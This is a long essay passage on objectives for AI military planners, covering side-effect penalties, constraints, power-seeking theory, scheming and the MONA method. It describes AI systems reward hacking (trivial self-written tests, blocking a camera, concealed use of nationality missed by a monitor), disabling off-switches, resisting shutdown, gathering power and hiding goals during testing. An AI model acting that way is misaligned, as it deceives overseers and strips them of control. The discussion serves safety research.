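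Stability is much easier to test in chess than in a country. Captures run out because the board has a limited number of pieces, but a country always has something unsettled, so a simulation that runs until things are stable might never stop. The designer has to decide which problems matter and how the simulator should play them out. Chess players also see the whole board, while an enemy in war can hide its weapons to make a situation look quiet. It can also attack once a week so that the situation never passes the test. A military staff could still use such a test without machine learning, as a list of threats that every simulation has to resolve before it ends.

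### How accurate the estimate has to be

An estimate of the aftermath can be crude and still lead to the right decision, because the planner only has to rank the plans correctly. Plan A's aftermath costs 180 and plan B's costs 60, a gap of 120. Plan B's fighting costs 30 more than plan A's, so the planner picks B whenever the estimated gap is above 30:

| Error in the estimates | Planner still picks B if |
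|---|---|
| Both are wrong by the same amount | Always |
| Both are too low by the same percentage | They include more than 25% of the true costs |
| A is too low and B too high by the same percentage | The error is below 37.5% |

Optimizing the next steps can also compensate for some errors in a learned terminal value, as *Infinite-Horizon Value Function Approximation for Model Predictive Control* (2025) finds in tests on a robot arm that has to reach around obstacles. But this corrects only errors about what happens within the simulated steps, so if the simulation ends at the ceasefire, it can't correct an estimate of the following winter.

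The table assumes two plans picked in advance. Estimation errors do more damage when a planner searches through many plans. Suppose every plan's aftermath has a true cost of 100, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 20. The lower of two estimates averages about 89, but the lowest of a thousand averages about 35. The planner would prefer that plan to one whose aftermath is correctly estimated to cost 60.

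*TD-M(PC)²* (2025) reports such overestimates in robots. It compared the value estimates of TD-MPC2, a planner that relies on a learned terminal value, with the average return over 100 episodes. The estimates were acceptable in simple tasks, but in tasks with many movements to control they were far too high and did not converge to the true values during training. A military campaign is more complicated than any of these tasks, and its staff cannot repeat the aftermath 100 times to check an estimate.

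An estimate can also be wrong because it assumes someone else will be in charge. *DPMPC* (2026) points out that some robot planners learn their terminal value under one policy but act under another, and that the resulting error disappears only when the two policies match. A military staff might base its estimate on wars after which a working civil service and foreign donors rebuilt the country. That estimate would be too optimistic for a plan that destroys the civil service, or for a war after which donors refuse to fund rebuilding.

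One safeguard is to distrust states on which several estimates disagree. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) lowers a terminal value according to the spread between estimates:

$$V_{\text{adjusted}} = V - \eta\, u$$

Here $u$ is the standard deviation of the estimates and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty, which rises when the disagreement is unusually large. If two aftermaths both have an estimated value of −100, but $u$ is 5 for one and 40 for the other, an $\eta$ of 1 lowers the values to −105 and −140. The paper treats disagreement only as a stand-in for error. Ten estimates based on the same few wars may agree closely and all be wrong.

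### A model of pressure on Iran

A recent model of conflict does put a negative value on one of its final states. Neamatian Monemi, Gelareh and Maculan (2026), in *Cognitive Warfare, Hybrid Pressure, and Sovereign Resilience*, study economic, media and psychological pressure on Iran from 2017 to 2026. Part of their work is a planner for the attacker. Iranian society can be in one of five states, from stable to high-intensity mobilization. At each step the attacker chooses baseline pressure, a stronger media campaign or a full surge, with intensities $w$ of 0.3, 0.6 and 1. The reward in state $s$ is

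$$R = w\left[10(s-1) - \Phi(s)\right]$$

The penalty $\Phi$ is 0, 0, 2, 22 and 50 for the five states, which gives these rewards at full intensity:

| State | Reward at full intensity | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stable | 0 | Surge |
| 2. Latent tension | 10 | Surge |
| 3. Local protests | 18 | Surge |
| 4. Widespread mobilization | 8 | Surge |
| 5. High-intensity mobilization | −10 | Baseline |

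The last state is absorbing, but the attacker keeps losing points there. Baseline pressure takes away 3 points a step, which adds up to −60 with the model's discount factor of 0.95. This state represents a failure for the attacker, because so much unrest leads Iran's institutions to unite. It does not represent Iran's collapse, which the paper examines in a separate model.

The value of −60 follows from a penalty that Neamatian Monemi and colleagues call "a stated modelling choice, not an estimated parameter". They chose it to reflect their reading of the conflict, in which the pressure on Iran did not achieve its aims. They acknowledge the concern that the penalty may alone account for the results, and list what would change if it were smaller. The transition probabilities are also modeling choices. Elsewhere, the paper uses published data on Iran's currency, inflation and poverty, but not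 to set the penalty.

The attacker also still escalates despite the negative value. In state 4, a surge is the best action even though it has a 50% chance of leading to the last state at the next step, compared with 15% for baseline pressure. The model offers no option to stop altogether. A surge is also more likely to push society back to state 3, where the attacker earns more. The values of the two actions are close, at −20.4 for a surge and about −21.7 for baseline pressure.

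Raising the penalty in the last state from 50 to 60 reverses this choice and makes baseline pressure the better action in state 4. The historical record contains nothing to show whether 50 or 60 is right, so whoever picks the number also decides whether the planner recommends a surge.

Even a well-measured penalty would cover only the attacker's losses. The reward omits poverty and deaths in Iran, and the attacker earns points for local protests regardless of how many people die in them.

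## Limiting irreversible harm with penalties and constraints

The Iran model depended on a penalty that nobody could check against the historical record. Other safeguards are meant to avoid the need for such estimates. They discourage or forbid changes that would be hard to undo, so that the people who govern after a war keep their options, whatever their goals turn out to be.

### Penalizing change

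Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the general form of such a penalty. At each step the planner receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task and $s_{t+1}$ is the situation after the action. The baseline $s'_{t+1}$ is a situation to compare it with, such as the one that would exist if the planner had done nothing. The measure $d$ gives the difference between the two, and the weight $\beta$ determines how heavily that difference is penalized.

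With a suitable $\beta$, the designer doesn't have to specify which objects a robot may break. If a vase stands in the shortest path across a room, the robot walks around it because the detour adds little distance. If the task is to make an omelette, the robot still breaks the eggs because the reward for the omelette is larger than the penalty.

In the earlier example, bombing four power stations saves 10, 5, 2 and 1 points in combat. If $d$ counts destroyed stations, $\beta$ works like a salvage value, and any $\beta$ between 5 and 10 again leads the planner to bomb only the first, as it should. With a $\beta$ of 3 it would bomb two, and with a $\beta$ of 12 it would bomb none. The planner no longer needs a forecast of the blackout, but the designer still has to choose $\beta$. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that did best on a hidden score of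 what the designers really wanted, but a military staff has no such score for a war.

### Relative reachability

Older safety methods asked only whether the planner could still return to its starting state. After one irreversible action the answer is no, and further damage costs nothing, so breaking a hundred vases is no worse than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues' measure, relative reachability, averages the loss over every possible state $s$:

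$$d_{RR} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s}\max\left(R(s'_t;s) - R(s_t;s),\, 0\right)$$

$|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. $R(x;s)$ is 1 if the planner is already in state $s$, 0 if it can't get there from $x$, and between 0 and 1 if getting there takes time. The formula ignores gains.

They tested it on gridworlds, small boards on which a planner moves one square at a time. In one, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck, and a slightly longer one pushes it aside. The planner can't fully undo either push, so the older measure gave both the maximum penalty and the planner took the shortest route. With relative reachability, the planner took the longer one.

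The measure works less well for the four power stations. If each station either works or doesn't, and nobody can rebuild one, there are 16 possible combinations:

| Stations destroyed | Combinations still reachable | $d_{RR}$ | Total saved in combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.75 | 15 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.875 | 17 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.94 | 18 |

Bombing the first station removes half of the options, but bombing the fourth adds only 0.06 to the measure. With $\beta$ above 20, the planner bombs no stations. Between 16 and 20 it bombs two, and below 16 it bombs all four. No value of $\beta$ makes bombing only the first station the single best choice. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, which could fix this, but someone would have to supply those weights.

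### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure lost goals instead of lost states. The designer supplies a set of extra reward functions, and the penalty adds up how much an action changes the planner's ability to score on each:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ is the highest return the planner could still earn on reward function $i$ after action $a$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The planner then maximizes

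$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight and the scale is the sum of the $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$.

The extra reward functions can be random. Turner and colleagues normally used 30 but found that five were enough. They argue that this works because an action that spoils many unrelated goals probably also spoils the one the designer meant.

In five gridworlds, the planner could do harm by wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off-switch, rescuing a vase and then putting it back in danger, or blocking a pallet on its way to someone. The new method avoided all five harms. An ordinary planner failed the first three tests, and relative reachability failed the off-switch and vase tests. But the version of the new method that passed every test had a perfect model of its environment, and a version without one disabled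 the off-switch.

The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. If it counted only losses, a planner could disable its off-switch without penalty, since staying on increases what it can do. But counting gains would also penalize a military planner for repairing a water plant.

Terminal states cause a further problem because the planner can earn nothing on any extra reward function after the episode ends. In these tests the episode ended at the goal, so finishing incurred the maximum penalty and earned $1-\lambda$. With $\lambda$ above 1, the planner never finished. If a war simulation ended at the ceasefire, the final penalty would be the same whether or not the country had electricity, and a large $\lambda$ could give the planner a reason to prolong the war. The simulation has to continue past the ceasefire for the penalty to be useful there.

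### Rewards for future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the reason side effects matter: someone may want to use the same environment for something else. When the current task ends, in state $s_T$, the planner receives a bonus for how well it could do an unknown next task from there:

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s_T) = \beta \sum_i F(i)\, V_i(s_T)$$

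$F(i)$ is the probability of task $i$, and $V_i$ is the value of $s_T$ for that task. In the experiments, every possible state was equally likely to be the next goal. Unlike a combat-only objective, the bonus gives the terminal state a value that depends on its condition.

One test used a board with coins to collect and boxes that can get stuck against walls. A planner rewarded for being able to return to its starting state got every box stuck, because picking up a coin had already made a return impossible. The future-task planner got none stuck on a board with two boxes. With three boxes, which still give far fewer states than a country has, the exact calculation ran out of memory, and a neural-network approximation caused about one side effect per episode.

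The bonus also made the planner interfere with people. In a simulated sushi restaurant, it took a dish off the conveyor belt before a person could eat it, because eaten sushi would be unavailable for later tasks. The remedy was to count only tasks that would still be possible if the planner had followed a default policy, such as doing nothing.

### The choice of baseline

Each standard baseline creates an odd incentive of its own:

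| Baseline | Odd incentive | Possible equivalent in war |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | Prevent changes that others make | Stop civilians from leaving a besieged city |
| Doing nothing from the start | Undo one's own good deeds | Save a dam the enemy has mined, then destroy it |
| Doing nothing for the latest step only | Leave delayed damage to happen | Open a dam's floodgates and never close them |

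In Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 tests, a planner penalized for changes from the starting state also took the sushi. Penalizing differences from a world in which the planner had never acted stopped this, but caused a problem in a task that rewarded the planner for taking a vase off a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the planner, so an intact vase counted as a deviation at every later step. Under several versions of the penalty, the planner collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

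Turner and colleagues remove that incentive by comparing each action with doing nothing for one step, so that each action is penalized only once. Krakovna and colleagues showed that this can leave an agent with no reason to prevent damage it has set in motion. In their example, a robot opens a door to go to the store, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the robot closes the door. The robot is penalized for the predicted damage when it opens the door. After that, the default outcome includes the broken vase, so closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues recommend comparing with the start of the episode instead, which can bring back the problem of the rescued vase.

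A planner also incurs no penalty for damage that would happen anyway. In the 2018 paper's example, a car on a winding road crashes if the driver does nothing, so the planner incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in it. If a war model predicts that a retreating enemy will blow up its power stations, a planner can bomb them first without penalty.

### Work in 2025 and 2026

Recent work extends these ideas to new settings, but the designer still has to choose a baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) keeps the one-step comparison and penalizes only negative changes. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a weight times the rate of harm relative to a reference action. The designer can specify that action or take it from an existing policy. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight automatically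 after each observed loss, but their method needs a harmless baseline and suits frequent small violations better than rare catastrophes.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have studied the side effects of language-model agents mostly in evaluation rather than training. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes declaring in advance how reversible each action is that an agent can take with its software tools, so that a program can look it up. A military staff could likewise label closing a bridge as reversible and demolishing it as irreversible.

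Other work changes whose options an objective protects. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) points out that attainable utility preservation protects the options of a single agent. This matters in war because an army that seizes a port gains options while the residents lose theirs. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) instead rewards an AI system for people's long-term ability to reach a wide range of goals, without guessing which goals they have. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) concludes that this approach seems to create many desirable incentives and some less desirable ones. In a war, the designer would also have to decide whether the objective should include enemy soldiers.

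### Prices and caps

A penalty is a price, and a planner pays it whenever the gain is larger. If destroying a hospital costs 50 points, a plan that saves 51 points by destroying it wins. Constrained optimization sets a cap instead:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}] \le d$$

The planner looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected reward among those whose expected harm is at most $d$. If harm is measured as the number of hospitals destroyed and $d$ is zero, the constraint rules out any policy that might destroy a hospital, however high its expected reward.

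Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that designers should start from caps whenever a requirement is non-negotiable. They show that in some problems no fixed penalty coefficient produces the solution that a cap would. The power stations are a borderline case, because no $\beta$ makes the planner clearly prefer to bomb only one, but a cap of 0.5 on $d_{RR}$ does. Finding a suitable coefficient can also be slow. In one of their examples, a designer needed seven training runs to find a penalty coefficient that removed half of a neural network's connections, while a constrained method could do it in one.

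Caps are also easier to audit than penalties. Anyone can check whether a plan destroys a hospital, and raising the limit from zero to one is a visible decision. Cutting the penalty from 50 points to 40 weakens the same protection but can look like routine tuning.

A cap does not discourage damage below it. A planner allowed to destroy two power stations will destroy both, although destroying the second improves the score by 5 points during combat and lowers it by 6 afterward. A designer can add a penalty to discourage this. A cap on harm also covers only the period in which the planner counts that harm. If the cap limits civilian deaths before the ceasefire, deaths in the following winter don't count toward it. A cap on bombing power stations avoids this problem because the bombing happens during the war, even if most of the harm comes later.

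### Caps in an air-strike planner

Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, trained planners for air strikes in the wargame Command: Modern Operations. For each mission a planner picks one of 8,640 courses of action, which combine routes, weapons, timing and other choices. Some of them amount to standing down. The planner has three limits:

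- At least 90% of the crewed aircraft survive. With four or six aircraft, this means all of them.
- Every surviving crewed aircraft returns with at least 15% of its fuel.
- No crewed aircraft enters closed airspace.

A planner trained on reward alone broke a limit in 44% of its 3,000 test missions. Its reward function did not account for closed airspace, and routes through that airspace scored slightly higher than the open routes the planners found. In the two scenarios with closed airspace, the planner flew through it in 1,000 of 1,200 missions. In one of those scenarios, a constrained planner that stayed out scored only about 0.035 points lower, compared with a typical score of 0.7.

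Bagci and colleagues' method blocks strike routes that cross closed airspace and accepts only plans that a learned model rates as low-risk. The plans it recommended broke a limit in 16 of 3,000 missions and never entered closed airspace.

One study allowed violations in 5% of missions. A planner trained to meet this limit on average had a violation rate of 3.4% over five scenarios, but all its violations came in one scenario, where the rate was 17%. A campaign-wide cap on civilian harm could similarly let a planner concentrate the harm in one city.

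The constrained planners also stood down in most runs of two scenarios in which safe and effective plans existed. A planner needs at least 59 trials without a violation to show with 95% confidence that a plan breaks a limit at most 5% of the time, and a cautious planner may never collect that many. The simulator runs a mission in three to four seconds, but nobody can observe 59 aftermaths of a war, so this kind of testing works only for limits on what happens during the mission.

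The three limits protect the side's own aircraft and keep them out of forbidden areas. Neither the limits nor the reward counts civilians, and no committed mission simulates more than 72 minutes of flight.

### No-strike lists and casualty thresholds

Armed forces already use limits to protect civilians. A no-strike list names places, such as hospitals, that forces may not attack. A restricted target is one they may attack only under stated conditions. A collateral-damage threshold caps the expected civilian harm from a strike. An engineer can encode the first two as rules for when an action is forbidden and the third as a cap on expected civilian harm.

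*No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2009) sets out the US military's rules for no-strike lists and collateral damage estimates. The Joint Chiefs' 2015 version includes procedures for nominating, verifying and approving entries on the lists, and for changing their status. According to Defense Daily, planners estimate the harm from a strike by examining the possible effects of different weapons, and they recommend ways to reduce the damage. Defense Daily also reports a concern that the estimates may be systematically too high or too low.

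These caps pass most of the four-question test from the discussion of terminal values. They need no model of the postwar years and no record of many past wars, and identifiable people set them. But the enemy can exploit them by storing weapons in a hospital, either to shield the weapons or to make the other side change the hospital's status.

Some military limits are flexible in practice. Until 2018, US military doctrine included a casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needed higher approval. Defense Daily reports that Lloyd Austin, a general who became defense secretary, was known to give commanders flexibility when the value impeded a strike. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch defended such values because they force a conversation about acceptable civilian casualties. A per-strike limit also doesn't cap total deaths over a campaign. With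 a cut-off of 10, a planner could order 100 strikes with nine expected deaths each without anyone reviewing the total of 900.

In the law of war, the principle of distinction works like a constraint because it forbids attacks on civilians, whatever the gain. Proportionality works more like a penalty. It forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, so a larger advantage can justify more harm. NATO's targeting doctrine (2016) calls for particular care near places on the no-strike list in the same paragraph that sets out distinction. The United States entered a reservation, arguing that the duty to minimize collateral damage comes from proportionality.

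### Why general penalties fit war badly

A penalty on all change is harder to use in war than a list, because wars are fought to bring about lasting change. Disarming an army or removing a government is meant to be irreversible, so a strong penalty discourages victory, while a weak one permits the blackout. *RLVP* (2026) tested the extreme case on AI agents and found that a penalty with no reward for the outcome reduced task success to zero in every run. A designer could exempt the intended changes, but would then have to list them.

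The enemy also changes the world, so the planner has to separate its own effects from the enemy's, and "doing nothing" has no agreed meaning. If an air-strike planner stands down, the aircraft stay out of danger, but an army that does nothing might hold its positions, withdraw, or carry on with yesterday's orders. Suppose the enemy would destroy two power stations if the army withdrew and none if it held its positions. Bombing those two stations then incurs no penalty if the baseline is withdrawal, but the full penalty if the baseline is holding positions.

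These penalties still require some forecasting of the postwar years. To calculate which options remain, the planner needs to know whether anyone can rebuild a power station, how long it would take and who would pay for it. This is easier than predicting every consequence of a blackout.

### Gaps in the list

Setting a cap takes less information, but the cap protects only what someone thought to list. Suppose a no-strike list includes every hospital but no power stations. The planner bombs all four stations to save 18 points in combat, and the hospitals lose power even though none of them is hit. If the staff adds the stations to the list, the planner may cut the transmission lines instead. If that saves 12 points, the new entry has lowered the planner's score by 6 points without helping the patients.

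Krakovna and colleagues expect more capable AI systems to be better at finding such gaps. A terminal constraint requiring every hospital to have power at the ceasefire would rule out both attacks if the simulator includes the grid, but the planner could still cut off the water.

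## Short-sighted optimization with far-sighted human approval

An officer who read that plan would probably notice that it cuts off the water, even if no list mentions water. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a training method that relies on this kind of judgment. The planner gets no credit for anything that happens after its current action, and people judge in advance what effects the action will have.

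Planners with a short horizon neglect the peace that follows a war, but a planner that gets no credit for later events also has less reason to deceive its operators, resist shutdown or gather influence for later use. A horizon long enough to make it count the aftermath could also give it reason to do these things.

### Short horizons and power

Suppose a planner can ask for control of the army's supply trucks. Delays from the handover subtract 5 points this month, but having control adds 1 point in each later month. If the objective covers 4 months, the planner loses 2 points by asking. If it covers 67 months, enough for the whole aftermath in the example of plans A and B, the planner gains 61. With the longer objective, the planner also has a reason to stop anyone from taking the trucks back.

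Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, give a mathematical version of this argument. They define a planner's power in state $s$ by how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

$V^*_R$ is the highest return available under reward function $R$. The formula subtracts the current state's reward, which the planner can't change, and the fraction converts the total into an average per step. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, and a terminal state keeps giving its own reward instead of the usual zero. A planner in a terminal state then has a power of 1/2, the average of the only reward it can get. A planner that can either stay where it is or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average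 of the higher of two random numbers.

With a discount factor of 0, the planner compares only the rewards of the next states, so options further ahead make no difference. If it maximizes average reward over an unlimited future, those options matter a great deal. Suppose shutdown leads to one permanent state and staying on gives access to nine others. If rewards are assigned at random, shutdown is the best choice only one time in ten. Turner and colleagues prove a general form of this result for most reward functions and conclude that such planners would generally prevent people from deactivating them if they could.

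The paper doesn't prove that the incentive grows steadily with the horizon. Some of its results about keeping options open hold at every discount factor, although they require symmetries that few environments have. The claim that planners with a discount factor near 1 tend to gather resources at others' expense is a conjecture. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) suggests that short-sighted planners might gather short-term power and far-sighted ones long-term power. A planner with a one-month horizon might therefore still take over the radio network for an offensive, but it would have no reason to keep the network afterward.

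The shutdown result also uses average reward, which gives no weight to any aftermath that eventually ends. A planner could therefore ignore five years without electricity and still have a reason to avoid shutdown.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the usefulness of power is not enough to predict that an agent will seek it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. Predicting a catastrophe would require showing that AI systems will want power enough to accept the harm of taking it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, argues that there is some truth in the idea that power helps with most goals, but that the idea may predict little, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by power without knowing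 its goals. It predicts more for agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

Thorstad's objection is weaker for a search program whose score includes only days of fighting and lost units, because no other values constrain it. But such a program can choose only from the actions in its simulator. TigerClaw's planner can't request trucks or resist shutdown. A language-model agent with access to an army's real networks might be able to do both, though it may also have learned the kind of scruples Thorstad describes. For the systems with the most opportunity to take such actions, the main question is therefore how well those scruples hold under pressure.

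### Goals that outlast the episode

A short horizon in the training objective does not guarantee that the trained system cares only about the short term. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines whether an AI system might perform well in training in order to gain power later. It distinguishes the incentivized episode, the period over which training rewards the system for results, from the intuitive episode, which is what people would naturally call an episode, such as one game. The two can differ by accident. For example, if the training software treats a ceasefire as a truncation, the incentivized episode extends into the peace.

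Even if the two match, a system could acquire a goal that extends further. One planner might want to end the war in as few days as possible, while another wants influence after the war and expects a good record to earn it. Both would choose the same actions in training and receive the same rewards, so training would not favor either. They would behave differently only if they had a chance to gain influence by prolonging the war.

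Trainers can create such chances on purpose and penalize any model that takes them. *Scheming AIs* discusses this method, called adversarial training, as a way to counter goals that extend beyond the episode. The tests must be convincing, because a model that recognizes a test could pass it and keep its goal.

Thorstad doubts the problem will become severe. Trained systems sometimes learn the wrong goal, such as collecting keys when the task was to open chests, but the known examples often involve very simple programs. Thorstad expects such errors to become rarer as systems grow more capable and train in more varied environments. When asked about the keys, GPT-4o explained why hoarding them would be a mistake.

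But a model's correct answer is weak evidence of how it will act. In the vending-machine tests, Claude Opus 5 recognized that fixing prices could be illegal and later moved toward fixing them anyway. Combat training also lacks the variety that Thorstad relies on, at least for the period after a ceasefire. If the simulator always stops at the ceasefire, it never exposes a wrong goal that affects behavior only afterward.

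### How MONA works

MONA, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", targets multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designer would not want, and it is multi-step if it needs at least two actions, none of which is enough alone. For example, a planner could cancel patrols so that it can later fight without any reports of attacks. MONA changes what training rewards, so it can remove an incentive but can't rule out a goal that the system acquired in some other way.

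Farquhar and colleagues train the planner to choose the action that maximizes

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and the approval $r^A$ is an overseer's forecast of how much the action improves or damages future prospects. Later rewards don't appear in the formula, so it is equivalent to using a discount factor of 0. The approval acts like a terminal value one step ahead, but it comes from a person's judgment rather than observed results.

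In the original power-station example, the planner has to decide on day 30 whether to bomb:

| Action on day 30 | Immediate reward | Approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb the power stations | −1 | −73 | −74 |
| Spare them and fight for 10 more days | −1 | −10 | −11 |

The planner spares the power stations without simulating the blackout. Any estimate above 10 points for the blackout would lead to the same decision. Without approval, the two actions would tie at −1.

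Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if the approval equals the best return still available after each action. If the approval equals the return an expert would get by taking over at that point, the planner does at least as well as the expert.

Their incentive theorem concerns what a planner gains by influencing. A planner has a control incentive on something if it could score higher by controlling it directly. The proof draws the decision problem as a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. A control incentive exists only where a chain of arrows runs from the action, through the thing in question, to a reward that counts for that action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such chains run through every later state:

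$$\text{action} \rightarrow \text{next state} \rightarrow \dots \rightarrow \text{later state} \rightarrow \text{later reward}$$

The planner therefore has an incentive to control all later states and rewards. Under MONA, later rewards don't count toward the current action, so the planner has an incentive to control only the next state, the immediate reward and the approval.

Under MONA, a planner that asks for the supply trucks loses 5 points now and receives none of the later savings, so it asks only if the approver values the request at more than 5 points. The approver can consider the next five years without making the planner's reward depend on what happens in them.

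The theorem leaves the planner with an incentive to mislead the approver about the current action, and it doesn't guarantee good behavior. In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah concede that a series of actions that each look good could still lead to a bad result. They also accept a version of Carlsmith's worry that a model might have goals that differ from its reward and choose an action now that commits it to those goals later.

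### Writing tests and blocking a camera

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash had some influence over its own evaluation. The model read a programming problem and wrote ten tests for a solution. Another copy of the model rated whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem well. The first model then wrote a program and earned points for the share of its tests that the program passed. Farquhar and colleagues told the first model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

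The researchers trained the model with ordinary reinforcement learning and with MONA, using identical rewards. Points for the program also reinforced the choice of tests in ordinary reinforcement learning, but not under MONA. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary version had learned to write very easy tests. On a list-sorting task, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA version wrote a program that sorted the list. It scored lower in training but higher on a separate set of high-quality tests.

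A campaign planner could be in a similar position if it helped to define the indicators of a stable ceasefire and was then rewarded for meeting them. MONA would stop the planner from choosing easy indicators to score well later, but not from cheating within a single step. In some runs, the MONA model wrote a program that only listed the expected answer to each test.

The second experiment, Camera Dropbox, uses a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The planner earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so the designers expect the planner to deliver one box. But the planner can push a box in front of the camera, which keeps the episode running, and then push both boxes into the hole.

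Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the planner optimized. They based approval on the value of each state to a planner that does the task as intended. With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, the planner delivered one box. As the horizon grew, it more often blocked the camera and scored twice. In a war, ceasefire monitors could have the same role as the camera, and a planner that earns points until they confirm a ceasefire could gain by keeping them away.

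They then added random errors to the approval. The planner needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with large errors there was a horizon at which it performed strongly without blocking the camera. This is encouraging for war planning, where forecasts of the aftermath will be rough. However, very noisy approval led to more cheating than no approval at all, although without approval the planner needed a longer horizon to learn the task. The errors were also random, while human forecasters may all be too optimistic.

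### Approval from simulated outcomes

A third experiment tested what happens when approval depends on results. A language model summarized loan applications and then decided on each loan from its summary alone. The designers wanted the model to ignore the applicant's nationality, although using it would have raised the score. The model learned to use nationality anyway under ordinary reinforcement learning, in a way that an automated monitor missed, but it did not learn to do so under MONA.

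Farquhar and colleagues then replaced the approver's judgment with a simulated outcome. A fixed copy of the model completed the task from each summary, and the quality of its decision became the approval. The unwanted use of nationality returned, even though the optimization was still short-sighted. A strategy now earned approval whenever it produced a good score, whether or not it looked sensible to anyone.

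The paper ranks six sources of approval, roughly from safest to least safe. The military equivalents in the right column are illustrations:

| Source of approval | Possible military equivalent |
|---|---|
| Overseer predicts how it would finish the task itself | Officers ask whether their own staff could complete the plan from here |
| Overseer predicts how useful the action is | Officers and civilian experts judge each step's effect on the peace |
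| A stronger predictor makes the forecast | A research team or prediction market estimates the effect |
| Simulation in which the overseer finishes the task | Officers play out the rest of the plan in a wargame |
| Simulation in which the AI finishes the task | A combat simulator plays out the planner's own plan |
| The real outcome | The army carries out the plan and scores the result |

A staff that approves a plan because a combat simulator scored it well is close to the bottom of this table. If the simulator stops at step $T$, its forecast contains only the rewards up to $T$, and the planner's objective becomes

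$$r^I + r^A = R_{t+1} + \left(\gamma R_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t-1}R_T\right) = G_{t:T}$$

This approval uses the original return with the original cutoff. On day 30, the simulator forecasts no further losses after the bombing and 10 points of losses if the power stations survive. The staff therefore approves the bombing, and the officer's signature adds no information about the blackout.

The same problem arises without any training if a staff approves whichever of many plans scores best in the simulator, which could happen with Thunderforge's overnight simulations. Officers can still use a simulator to find flaws, such as a convoy that runs out of fuel. But people have to judge the aftermath separately, and a good combat score should not count as evidence about it.

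Approvers can use history to judge an action's long-term effects. MONA rules out approval that depends on what happens after the planner's own actions, but an approver may study how earlier blackouts affected hospitals. Farquhar and colleagues would allow large forecasting exercises and thousands of hours of research on a single action.

### Approval by commanders and political authorities

MONA has a clear advantage over the safeguards in the four-question test because its planner doesn't need data on postwar years or a simulator of peacetime. But it shifts the difficulty to the human approvers, who need foresight, time and authority.

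Knowledge of a strike's long-term effects, the authority to stop it, and the choice of what peace to seek may belong to different people. An electrical engineer may know how long a grid takes to rebuild, a commander can cancel a strike, and a government decides what kind of peace it wants. Denzel (2026) argues in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* that the choice of what matters most can't be found in data and has to come from someone with authority. Denzel, a Marine Corps planner at US Forces Japan, is writing about commanders, but the point also applies to the governments above them. In a NATO operation, the North Atlantic Council would be a natural source of guidance on the aftermath.

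An approver can have a short horizon too. A commander who will leave the post in six months, or a minister who faces an election, may give little thought to the third winter after the ceasefire. The planner would then learn to neglect that winter. It would help if the approvers included officials who will have to run or pay for reconstruction.

Approvers also have to decide how much to approve at once. MONA gives no protection within a step, so Farquhar and colleagues advise steps small enough for people to evaluate accurately and too small to do unacceptable damage. If a government approves a whole campaign at once, the campaign is a single step, and the planner has an incentive to make it look good. Daily approval would be safer, but even a day may be too long, since an air force can destroy a power grid in one night.

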